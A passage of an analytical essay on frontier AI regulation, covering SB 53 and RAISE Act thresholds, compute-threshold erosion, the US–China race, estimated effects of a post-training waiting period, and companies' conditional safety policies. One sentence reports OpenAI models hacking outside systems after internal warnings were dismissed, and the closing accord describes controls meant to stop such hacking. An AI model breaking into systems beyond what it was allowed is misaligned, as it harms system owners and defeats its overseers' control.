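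Critics of Amodei's essays come from both left and right. Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026), in the conservative *National Review*, says that Amodei asked the government to impose his own proposed rules on all frontier companies. Noah's *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (2026) supports regulation but opposes leaving it to Anthropic and OpenAI. Karpf makes the most specific case. He believes that Amodei is sincere, but says that he has called for regulation "only of the sort that gives Anthropic a comparative advantage", because it would require rivals to adopt testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. Karpf also doubts that evaluators embedded at the developers would stay independent. If the developers pay them well, they depend on the developers, and if they earn a fifth of what the engineers beside them earn, they will soon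 apply for the engineers' jobs. He prefers stronger government enforcement to a system the industry designs.

### What a company's interest in a rule proves

Yandle's bootleggers profited from the Sunday bans, but that is not evidence about whether Sunday drinking was harmful. Likewise, Anthropic's interest in a safety rule does not show that the rule is wrong. Interests are also spread fairly evenly in this debate. Andreessen and Horowitz invest in start-ups that might have to comply, and Cohere competes with the companies that Gomez criticizes. Rejecting every argument made by an interested party would leave very few on either side.

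It makes more sense to ask whether a duty reduces the danger, and whether a cheaper one would reduce it as much, than to ask why a company supports it. A large developer deserves suspicion if it insists on an expensive procedure when a cheap one would protect the public equally well, or if it asks for a closed list of approved auditors. Asking rivals to publish safety plans, as Anthropic did when it endorsed SB 53, is harder to explain as an attack on them, because writing a plan costs a frontier developer so little. Motive matters more when legislators can't judge a duty themselves and have to rely on the company's expertise, but they could then get a second opinion from someone who won't have to comply.

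### Exempting smaller firms

Supporters of AI safety laws answer the problem of fixed costs by exempting small firms through a coverage threshold, which is the size, revenue or amount of training computation above which a rule applies. Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, concedes that any compliance burden hurts start-ups more than large companies. But the original RAISE bill, which he was defending, applied only to companies that spent more than $100 million on training. He argues that very few start-ups have that much, and that those that do "can probably afford to write down and follow a safety plan".

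Under the text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. It counts as a large frontier developer if it, its parent company and its other affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

| Duty under SB 53 | Frontier developers below the revenue line | Large frontier developers |
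|---|---|---|
| Report on each new frontier model | Basic facts, such as its intended uses and restrictions | The same, plus summaries of risk assessments and of outside evaluators' involvement |
| Published safety framework | None | Publish it, follow it and review it yearly |
| Serious safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The same |
| Risks from the company's own use of its models | None | Regular summaries to the state, by default every three months |

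The RAISE Act now uses the same two thresholds. New York first defined large developers by their spending on training computation, as Salib describes, and then switched to California's revenue test. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) adds that the act does not cover companies that only use, host or build applications on other companies' models. This excludes most small AI businesses. A firm that retrains a large open-weight model is harder to classify under SB 53, because the law counts the original training run together with later fine-tuning.

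These thresholds largely answer the objection about budgets, at least for the state laws. A company with revenue of $500 million or less is exempt from the costliest duties. Even if those duties cost $25 million, a company just above the threshold would pay at most 5% of its revenue.

### What the exemption costs

A law that exempts some competitors is not uniform. A covered developer may have to compete with an exempt one that sells a similar model and pays for none of the required precautions. If the rule concerns paperwork, the difference in cost is probably too small to matter. But during the wait that Amodei proposes, an exempt developer could go ahead with its next model while the covered ones waited. The California legislature wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but it also acknowledged that such companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks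 and require further legislation.

A threshold also gives companies a reason to stay below it. If passing $500 million in revenue would add $25 million in costs, a developer that keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar of revenue earns more by stopping at $500 million than by growing to any figure below $625 million. Few AI companies would hold back for long when their sales might double in a year, but slower-growing businesses do. Many French labor rules begin at 50 employees, and *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) found that an unusual number of French firms stopped just short of 50.

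SB 53 blocks some of the obvious ways to avoid its thresholds. It counts affiliates' revenue, so a large company can't get under the revenue threshold by moving its AI laboratory into a small subsidiary. It also counts the computation used in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can't get under the computation threshold by shifting work to the later stages of training. But a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell yet may spend billions on training and still fall below the revenue threshold, which leaves it with only the basic duties. New York's original test, which was based on spending, would have covered it.

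Another gap is distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a large model's output to give it similar abilities. According to JD Supra, the RAISE Act as first signed covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in computation, while SB 53 has no explicit provision for them. The final New York law follows California's on which models it covers, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains.

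### When capable models need less computation

The threshold of 10^26 operations is awkward because some frontier models fall below it. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations. Many had used "considerably less", as quoted in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). The total includes reinforcement learning, as SB 53's does.

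Anthropic is still a frontier developer if even one of its models exceeds the compute threshold, as outsiders believe its largest ones do. But SB 53's reporting duties apply only to frontier models, so the company does not have to report on a model below the threshold, however capable it is. Suppose two large developers release equally good models, one trained with 0.8 × 10^26 operations and the other with 1.6 × 10^26. Only the less efficient developer has to report on its model. The law then treats two large developers differently for a reason unrelated to safety, and it gives both another reason to use less computation.

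Kaplan's disclosure also weakens Sacks's comparison. Sacks put the leading models at around 10^27 operations, a hundred times Anthropic's proposed threshold of 10^25, but most of the year's Claude models were within a factor of ten of that threshold.

Sam McCandlish, another co-founder of Anthropic, said that a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs of training compute alone misses some capable models and had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, outside the rules, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believes it trains models more efficiently. If he is right, the proposal would be a poor way to raise rivals' costs, although each additional report would cost little for a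 company that already tests and documents its models.

Lowering the line helps for only a limited time. If better methods divide the computation needed for a given capability by r each year, a model that needs C operations today will fall to a threshold T after

t = ln(C/T) / ln(r)

years. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on backslashN's post, considered the possibility that Fable 5.0, one of Anthropic's most capable models, took 3 × 10^26 operations. He also guessed that methods introduced in 2026 cut the requirement to a third, which would already bring a model of that quality down to SB 53's line. The table starts from his figure of 3 × 10^26 and shows how long each threshold would last at different rates of progress.

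| Computation needed each year falls to | Years until the model needs only 10^26 | Years until it needs only 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 1.6 | 4.9 |
| One third | 1.0 | 3.1 |
| One sixth | 0.6 | 1.9 |

A tenfold cut in the threshold therefore gains between about one and three years. In the meantime it covers more developers, and it will cover smaller ones as chips get cheaper, which is the reasonable part of Sacks's complaint. A revenue test can keep smaller developers out, but it would also exempt a small company that had trained a dangerous model cheaply. McCandlish describes the 10^25 line as one for large developers, so whether Sacks's "eventually" comes true depends mostly on how the bill defines "large" and whether that definition keeps up with the industry's growth.

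California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to change SB 53's definitions. The law directs the department to prefer tests that developers can apply before training begins and that outsiders can check. Developers can estimate computation beforehand because they plan training runs in advance, but it is harder for outsiders to check because most developers keep their totals secret from competitors.

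McCandlish would also look at what models can do, but a developer cannot know that for certain until it has trained the model. Kaplan considers pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. That measure omits any gains from reinforcement learning. A threshold based on capability would cover the right models more reliably, but every small company near the line would have to pay for tests to find out whether it was exempt.

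## The case that national rules help rivals who are not bound by them

A uniform federal or California safety rule burdens every American frontier developer alike, but may not burden a Chinese company at all. In a published letter to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, OpenAI (2025) argued that Chinese AI companies "aren't likely to abide by US state laws" and would gain from inconsistent rules that slowed their American rivals. Senator Ted Cruz said the same year that the way to beat China was "to outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, quotes many such statements in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), including Vice President Vance's warning that too much regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off".

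OpenAI's complaint was narrower than Cruz's. The company asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it had a safety agreement with a federal agency or had signed the European Union's code of practice, so it objected more to conflicting rules than to regulation itself. A single national law would resolve most of that complaint but not Cruz's, which applies to any rule that binds only firms within the country.

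The objection is strongest where customers can easily switch. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (August 2026) that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had lifted Anthropic's annualized revenue above $65 billion. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the best open model three points behind the best closed one on a widely used index, at 60% of the price. If a safety rule makes American models more expensive or slower to improve, some customers will switch to models the rule doesn't cover. America then loses business, and the rule protects fewer people. Opponents of environmental law made the same prediction about factories, and economists have since tested it with data on trade and plant location.

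Mozilla's figures also suggest that closed-model developers would lose more customers by losing their lead in quality than by raising prices to cover compliance. Customers who pay two-thirds more for a closed model are presumably paying for its quality, so few would leave over another 2% on the price.

### What testing costs

In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025), the blogger Scott Alexander estimated what SB 53, the RAISE Act and a proposed federal bill would cost AI companies, using the cost of testing for catastrophic capabilities as a gauge. Two nonprofits, METR and Apollo Research, do similar tests on budgets that he estimated at $5 million and $15 million a year. He allowed $25 million for a big company because it pays higher salaries. He guessed that OpenAI's GPT-6 would cost between $25 billion and $75 billion to train, so by his figures testing would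 cost a thousandth of that or less.

People at AI laboratories told Alexander that most of the burden would be complexity, staff and delay, and suggested a total of 1% of training costs. He added another 1% for what he expected safety advocates to ask for next, mainly outside audits and chips that report their location. He put American computing power at ten times China's. If American training runs cost 2% more, that advantage falls to 10/1.02, or about 9.8-fold.

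The result holds even if the 2% figure is much too low. At 10%, the advantage is still 9.1-fold, and cutting it to fivefold would take ten separate measures of that size. The tenfold starting point may be a little high. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, a ratio of roughly seven to one. A 2% cost would reduce that ratio from 7.2 to 7.1.

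His figure for training costs is less certain, and testing would take a larger share of a cheaper run. Spending $25 million on testing would equal 2.5% of the cost of a $1 billion training run. But the same testers can work on several models a year, so it is fairer to compare the $25 million with a large developer's annual budget, which is far bigger than the cost of one such run.

Alexander thinks chip exports matter far more. He cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, of the computing power each country would add in 2026. America would add 31 times as much as China without smuggling, and 10 times as much with smuggling at its usual rate. If the US government let Nvidia sell China its better chips, the ratio would fall to about 2. He points out that Sacks, who opposes safety regulation partly because of China, also worked to loosen the export controls. The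 charge of inconsistency is fair, but it doesn't show that safety rules are harmless.

He also doubts that safety rules would shrink the American lead at all. SB 53 makes developers disclose how they protect unreleased models from theft, which may keep Chinese spies out. Chips that report their location would be harder to smuggle. And if a light rule prevents an accident, it may also prevent the much heavier rules that would follow one.

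### Friction inside a company

The essayist Rohit Krishnan agrees with most of these points in *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* (2025) but rejects the conclusion. He argues that the 1–2% estimate assumes a company can do its safety work separately from everything else. In practice, he says, researchers have to wait for evaluators, explain their work to them and change their plans, which slows the whole organization. His example is Facebook, where about 2,000 of 80,000 employees, or 2.5%, work in the legal department. He thinks the strain on the business is far greater than that percentage suggests, though he allows that the lawyers may prevent enough trouble to be worth it.

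Alexander answered that his figure already included this friction. The direct cost was about 0.1%, and he had multiplied it by ten because people at the laboratories had mentioned complexity, staff and delay. Raising the figure again would count the friction twice. Krishnan was willing to accept 1–2% as an insider's estimate of extra cost, but he regards friction as a limit on an organization's speed that more spending can't remove.

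Neither Alexander nor Krishnan has measured how much safety rules slow AI companies down. Alexander relies on informal conversations, and Krishnan gives no figure for how much Facebook's lawyers slow it down. The effect probably depends on the rule. Alexander's estimate seems reasonable for SB 53, because a team can write and publish a safety plan while researchers keep working. Krishnan's objection is much stronger against a rule that requires approval before each large training run, because the researchers themselves would have to wait. He also expects light rules to become stricter, as they did in finance after 2008 and in aviation after the September 11 attacks.

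Alexander and Krishnan also disagree about China's strategy. Alexander believes China expects to trail in models for about a decade and hopes to win by putting AI into factories, drones and public services sooner. If so, the rules to worry about would be those on using AI, such as Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which as passed required schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI in decisions to assess it for discrimination every year. Krishnan doubts that China will stay content with second place in models. Liang Wenfeng, who runs the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, has said he believes in superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The Chinese government can also redirect money quickly when it sees an opportunity.

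### Turning cost into time

Delay is a bigger threat to a lead than cost is. Alexander reckons that ten times the computing power is worth one to two years. If every equal percentage of computing power buys the same amount of time, a cost increase of x shortens the lead by

T × ln(1 + x) / ln 10,

where T is the time that a tenfold advantage is worth. With T between one and two years, a 2% cost increase takes three to six days off the lead, and a 10% increase takes off two to four weeks. A rule that held up all progress for 60 days would take off 60 days. To do as much damage through cost alone, a rule would have to make training between 21% and 46% more expensive.

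However, the waiting period that Amodei proposed in November would allow some progress to continue. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a developer could not use a much more capable new model to improve later frontier models, according to the passage that Lifland (2026) reproduces in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. Meanwhile, the developer could sell the new model to customers, use it for other work and continue its research with the previous model. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers those 14 days hopelessly inadequate.

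Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated the effect with a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, the research group Lifland belongs to. They found that a 60-day wait after each new model would postpone superintelligence by 126 days in total, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. If research stopped completely during each 60-day wait, six generations of models would lose 360 days. The estimated delay is much smaller because researchers carry on with the best model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

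Lifland got similar results for a wait of 60 to 90 days. His middle estimates, from very wide ranges, are that it would delay AI that can fully automate AI research by about two months and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. He assumed, generously, that the rule would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement. He also put the effect of Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next training run at only two or three days, because other research continues in the meantime, though he considers that figure slightly too low.

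### How far the followers trail

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on a common index of test scores. It measures an open-weight model's gap as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December, the best open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights were released on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until somebody releases a better open model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind, so the leading alternative for customers who want to run a model themselves is Chinese.

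Other measures give longer gaps. According to Mozilla, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average gap between open and closed models at about four months. Mozilla's own estimate, based on the length of tasks that models can complete, is 4.4 months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, finds a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity. The cybersecurity gap matters to governments because they care more about hacking than about average scores.

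The wait restricts research, so a lead is better compared with the delay the wait causes than with the length of the wait. Judged by length alone, a wait of 60 to 90 days would use up most or all of a 93-day lead. The table instead subtracts 126 days, Gould and Bostock's figure for the delay caused by a 60-day wait, from three of the measured gaps. The last column assumes, for illustration, that followers slow down half as much as leaders.

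| Gap now | Leaders' position if followers don't slow down | If followers slow down half as much |
|---|---|---|
| 93 days (Raschka) | 33 days behind | 30 days ahead |
| 4 months (Epoch AI's average) | 4 days behind | 59 days ahead |
| 6.5 months (Barry, cybersecurity) | 72 days ahead | 135 days ahead |

With the shortest gap, the American developers keep their lead if the followers slow down by at least 26% as much as the Americans do. Some slowing is likely because the followers' progress depends partly on reading the leaders' papers, copying their products and training on their models' answers. A follower that learns mostly by copying can't get far ahead of the work it copies. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reported in July that Anthropic blamed unauthorized distillation for Chinese companies' rapid progress.

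But the wait could also help the followers. Amodei's proposal lets the developer sell its new model at once, so a foreign laboratory that obtained access could use the model in its own research before the developer could. A rule that limits internal use would work better with tight controls on who may buy the model. Protecting the model's weights from theft, which Alexander counts in favor of SB 53, doesn't prevent distillation, because distillation requires only the model's answers.

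The comparison leaves out private models. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with models they had not released, and a wait on internal use begins when training ends, perhaps well before public release. Chinese companies may also have private models better than their public ones. The table's comparison also holds only if the gap measured on today's tests stays the same until superintelligence. If research increasingly consists of running large numbers of AI agents, the country with seven times the computing power should pull ahead, and a 60-day wait might set it back only slightly. If the followers find more efficient methods, the lead could disappear even without a rule.

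So the objection has some force against Amodei's wait in its strict form, if we assume the shortest measured gap. It has very little force against the disclosure and testing duties in the present state laws, which would take days. Considering the same facts, Lifland believes that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, and that no plausible American lead is long enough for that without an agreement with China.

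### Whether a lead buys security

Abiri rejects any trade of safety rules for speed in an AI race. He argues that deregulating to win makes a country more secure only if all three of these assumptions are true: that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, that safety rules slow development enough to matter, and that reaching the frontier first makes a country safer on balance.

His evidence against the first assumption is how quickly abilities spread. On a popular ranking in which users vote between two models' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The cost of running a model of a given quality fell 280-fold in about two years, so latecomers could match old achievements cheaply. Researchers also take their skills with them when they change jobs, and 47% of top researchers in 2022 had earned their first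 degrees in China. He concludes that a country that drops its safeguards to gain a lead accepts permanent risks for a temporary benefit.

The American lead has lasted longer than Abiri's figures might suggest. Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 10% to 15% on average over the year before June 2026, when it fell to 6%, according to ChinaTechNews's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). These percentages show that the gap remained after Abiri's data ended, but not that it widened, because they come from a different measure. Followers seem to match each model within months, while the leaders release better ones and remain some months ahead.

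The value of a rolling lead of a few months depends on what happens next. Abiri concedes that giving up rules might be rational if a year's superiority brought decisive advantages, such as breakthroughs in defense. People who expect AI to build ever better AI think that even a few months could be decisive. One reader of Krishnan's essay disagreed, arguing that a rival that starts the same process a few months later could still win if its systems improve faster. Nobody has evidence from such a race. Abiri's argument is fairly persuasive for ordinary commercial and military uses, because a small head start in a chatbot or a targeting system is rarely decisive.

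He is less convincing on export controls, which he says have done little to preserve a lead. He cites a study of 30 semiconductor companies that found no harm to innovation among the firms affected. But chip companies' research spending is weak evidence of how much computing power China can get. Liang has called access to chips his biggest obstacle, as Krishnan notes, and China's share of the world's AI computing power remains small.

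Abiri's security argument doesn't depend on the exact length of the lead. A developer that skips safety tests may build a model that helps terrorists make a pathogen, or one that nobody can control. Either would endanger the developer's own country and others. If rivals can copy the model within months, they get the dangerous abilities too. The United States could win the race and still be less safe than it would have been with more testing and a smaller lead.

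### China's own rules

Chinese developers have rules of their own to follow. China's Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers to file their algorithms with the government, undergo security assessments and keep output in line with "core socialist values". According to Abiri, regulators softened the final version by dropping a general licensing requirement and an unrealistic demand that output be accurate, but they kept the controls on content. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated material, and amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 added a broad provision on AI ethics and risk monitoring.

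The Interim Measures apply only to services for the public. A Chinese laboratory can train a model and use it in its own research without meeting them, while Amodei's wait would restrict that activity in America. The Measures also deal mainly with political content and social harms, whereas SB 53 and the RAISE Act deal with catastrophes. A Chinese company that launches a chatbot at home may well face more official scrutiny beforehand than an American one. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor whom Abiri cites, nevertheless argues that Beijing's leniency may give Chinese AI companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones. This advantage seems clearer over companies in Europe than over those in the United States, which has no comparable federal law.

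### Binding foreign developers

A country can apply its rule to everyone who sells there, wherever they are based. The EU does this for general-purpose models, and China's measures cover any service offered to the public in China. Such a rule removes the foreign seller's advantage in the home market but not in other countries. It is also harder to enforce on a foreign developer's internal work than on the models it releases. A regulator can test a foreign model before it goes on sale, and can test an open-weight one without asking its developer, but it can't easily check whether a laboratory in Hangzhou waited 60 days before using a model in its research.

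Open-weight models often have no seller to hold responsible, but many customers use them through hosting companies instead of running them on their own machines. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, an American host, handles over 40 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day, twice what OpenAI's service for developers handled at the end of March. A law could require hosts to offer only models that have passed a safety test. It would not cover businesses that run models on their own hardware, which would give other businesses a reason to buy hardware. A ban on open models would go much further. Mozilla reports that Washington debated one this summer and decided against it.

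Another approach is to slow the rival down. Amodei supports three export-control bills for this purpose, which Mowshowitz lists as Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. They would make a domestic delay less risky by lengthening the lead over Chinese laboratories, but they would not make those laboratories more careful.

An agreement between the two governments could do that, but the record is discouraging. As Abiri recounts, the only binding commitment in the declaration from the 2023 Bletchley Park AI safety summit was to meet again, and company reporting under the G7's Hiroshima process is voluntary. More recently, the White House set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. He wants talks with Beijing to continue while the export controls stay in place.

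Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He wants the United States to threaten to throttle China's AI development unless China agrees to a slower pace for both countries. Lifland would start with an American pause to gain time and show China that the offer was serious. If China still insisted on racing, he would have the United States resume development, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead.

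## The case that AI companies already compete on safety

The arguments so far mostly treat safety as a burden that a company would drop if its rivals let it. Amodei's "race to the top" is more hopeful. It assumes that safer practices can help a company attract staff and customers and improve its reputation, so its rivals copy them. If that competition is strong enough, there is little need for a safety law.

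### How caution can spread without a law

In his November essay, Amodei describes several ways one company's safety practices can spread to others. A company can publish technical methods for making models safer, which its rivals can adopt, and detailed analyses of risk, which help the public oversee the industry. He writes most about recruitment. Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, he says, and many joined because they knew the company for some responsible practice. He asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was. Once a few candidates have done so, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

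Recruitment is a believable channel because frontier developers hire from the same small pool of researchers, and losing a few of them hurts. But the evidence is one chief executive's recollection, without figures, and a rival can take an interest in a practice without adopting it. Job candidates can reward only the safety practices they can see from outside. They can read a published policy, but they can't easily find out how long a team tested a model before release.

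Amodei admits to a tension in the race-to-the-top strategy. A company can do more to improve its rivals' safety practices if it leads the field, but leading also speeds the field up. He denies that the strategy means rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds the unsafe kind. Still, developers would want to lead anyway, and his argument gives each of them a safety reason to do so.

Some opponents of regulation could go further and argue that rules would replace this rivalry with paperwork. Sacks's faith in market pressure suggests this argument, as does the complaint by OpenAI's Lehane that a patchwork of state laws takes engineers away from more useful safety work. That effect is plausible because once a law prescribes what a safety report must contain, a company's lawyers may advise it to publish nothing more, and candidates comparing two such reports will see little difference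 between them.

However, companies can exceed a legal minimum. After SB 53 came into force, Anthropic brought in embedded evaluators and began its 14-day wait. This is only one company, and it acted partly to promote a stricter law, but its example suggests that light rules leave room for voluntary effort.

### What business customers will pay for

The customer channel is easier to study with economics. In Tsoy's model of travel agencies with chatbots, the AI provider first decides how much safety training to do, then bargains with each agency over a fee. Each agency chooses how much safety training of its own to add. Finally, the agencies compete by choosing how much to sell, as in the two-firm market described earlier.

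Accidents damage the agencies' reputations or get them fined, but the provider still has a reason to make its model safer, because the agencies will pay a higher fee for a safer model.

An agency's cost per unit is

a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β.

Here a is the cost with a perfectly safe model, and b is the extra cost of accidents with a model that has had no additional safety training. The agency collects k examples for safety training. The provider's own training is n, which includes 1 for the safety that the model starts with. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, allows for the provider's general examples being less useful for the agency's particular task, and a larger β means that accidents fall faster as training grows. If the provider hasn't already done enough, each agency keeps collecting examples until its chatbot's safety level, k + n^ρ, reaches

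s = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1 + β)),

where λ is the price of an example and A measures how sharply the agency's profit falls when its unit costs rise.

An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and sells more, partly by taking customers from the other agencies. It counts those customers as a gain, although the industry as a whole gains nothing when they switch. Each agency's A is therefore larger than the value that would maximize joint profit, by a factor of

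(2 + g(m − 2))/(2 − g),

where m is the number of agencies and g again measures how alike their products are. With g at 0.5 and β at 1, two agencies choose 15% more safety than would maximize their joint profit, and five agencies choose 53% more.

These percentages compare the agencies with a cartel, so they don't show that more competition makes chatbots safer. When five agencies share a market, each sells less than if there were two, so each gains less from preventing accidents. In this example, each of the five chooses about 17% less safety than each of the two. The excess may also disappear once one counts the benefit to the agencies' customers as well as profits. By Tsoy's formulas, it always disappears with two agencies, and with five it remains only if g is above about 0.59.

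The provider's training improves every agency's chatbot, but the provider has to bargain for its share of the benefit, so it may do too little training. The table illustrates this with invented figures for ten agencies, each of which wants a safety level of 10. Training examples cost 1 each. The number of its own examples that each agency can replace is the square root of the amount of training the provider does, so 25 units of the provider's training replace 5 of the agency's examples. The AI model is worth 30 to each agency, minus the costs of accidents (100 divided by the safety level) and the agency's own training. The provider collects half of what remains.

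| Provider's training | Each agency's own training | Chatbots' safety level | Provider's profit | Change in combined profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.25 (no rule) | 7.5 | 10 | 57 | None |
| 25 | 5 | 10 | 51 | +6 |
| 100 | 0 | 10 | 1 | −19 |
| 121 | 0 | 11 | −15 | Provider leaves |

Without a rule, the provider stops at 6.25. Going on to 25 would cost it another 18.75 and save the agencies 25 between them, so a law requiring 25 would raise combined profit, though the provider's own profit would fall by about 6. The law wouldn't make the chatbots any safer, because the agencies would cut their own training to match. A stricter rule improves safety only above 100, where the agencies have stopped training altogether. At about 101, the provider starts to lose money and leaves the market. The provider could meet a stricter standard if its AI model were more useful. If the model were worth 40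 to each agency instead of 30, the provider could meet a requirement of about 161.

A rule on the finished chatbots works better in this example. A required safety level of 12 would cost the provider less than 2, since the agencies would do the extra training with examples that suit their own tasks. Tsoy finds more generally that neither kind of standard lowers safety as long as everyone stays in the market, though a very strict one may lead the agencies to give up on AI. In an earlier model by Laufer and colleagues, which had a single customer firm, a weak standard could lower safety.

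We can learn little from this about the race to the top between developers. Tsoy's main model has only one provider, so it can't show whether rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI makes either of them more careful. It also leaves out catastrophes. Applying the formula for s to them goes beyond what Tsoy intended, but it gives a rough idea of how little a firm might do to prevent harm to people who aren't its customers. If β is 1, a firm that bore 1% of the harm from its accidents would choose a tenth of the safety it would choose if it bore all the harm.

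### How far safety policies have spread

Published safety policies are a better test of whether developers copy one another. In these policies, developers explain how they will evaluate their models for severe risks and which safeguards they will use. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with such policies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Cohere. No American law required these policies at the time, so they are some evidence that the race to the top has worked.

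Governments deserve part of the credit for companies' safety policies. At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such policies, and four more joined later. Eight of the twenty had still not published one at the time of the count. Meta's policy came out 17 months after Anthropic's. Open-weight models are only about four months behind closed ones on average, so rivals seem to catch up with a model's abilities much faster than Meta followed Anthropic in publishing a safety policy.

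The companies have also kept their promises unevenly. When researchers scored companies on public evidence that they had kept eight voluntary commitments to the White House, OpenAI got 83% and Apple 13%. The six highest scorers were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body. That fits Amodei's account fairly well, since several of these companies compete for the same researchers and customers. But scores were especially low on protecting model weights from theft. Companies may be neglecting this work because outsiders can't see it, or they may be doing it and not disclosing it for security reasons.

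Press attention tends to come after the damage. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a September 2026 *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Around the same time, Altman said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". The bad publicity may have made the company more careful, but it came too late to prevent the hacking.

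### Promises that depend on rivals

Some companies' safety policies take competitors' behavior into account. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, lets the company adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also says it would keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

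Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of October 2024 had a similar clause. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous level of capability without equivalent ones. It reasoned that it would then be adding little to the danger. In that case, it would also acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, separating the measures it would take alone from those it thought the whole industry should take. It also dropped its promise to pause training if its safeguards were not ready.

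These clauses are hard to reconcile with a strong race to the top. If caution reliably attracted staff and customers, a company would gain by keeping its safeguards when a rival dropped its own. The clauses suggest that OpenAI and Anthropic expect caution to put them at a disadvantage, at least when the safeguards are expensive or the delay is long.

A conditional promise can still discourage a rival from cutting corners, because doing so may provoke others into doing the same. In the payoff table used earlier, a rival that cuts corners gains 2 in the first round and loses 2 in every later round if the other firm is careless from then on. The rival will therefore stay careful if it values each round at least half as much as the one before.

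This kind of deterrence works best between two firms that can watch each other closely. But a dozen companies have safety policies, other developers have none, and the least careful developer can trigger everyone else's exceptions. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective makes its clause safer but also weakens the threat to a careless rival. A uniform safety rule would stop American developers from triggering the exceptions, but it would not stop a Chinese laboratory from releasing a powerful open-weight model without safeguards.

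### The White House accord

Six companies made the same promises together on 29 September 2026, when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes the chips that most developers use. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

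1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and behavior during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

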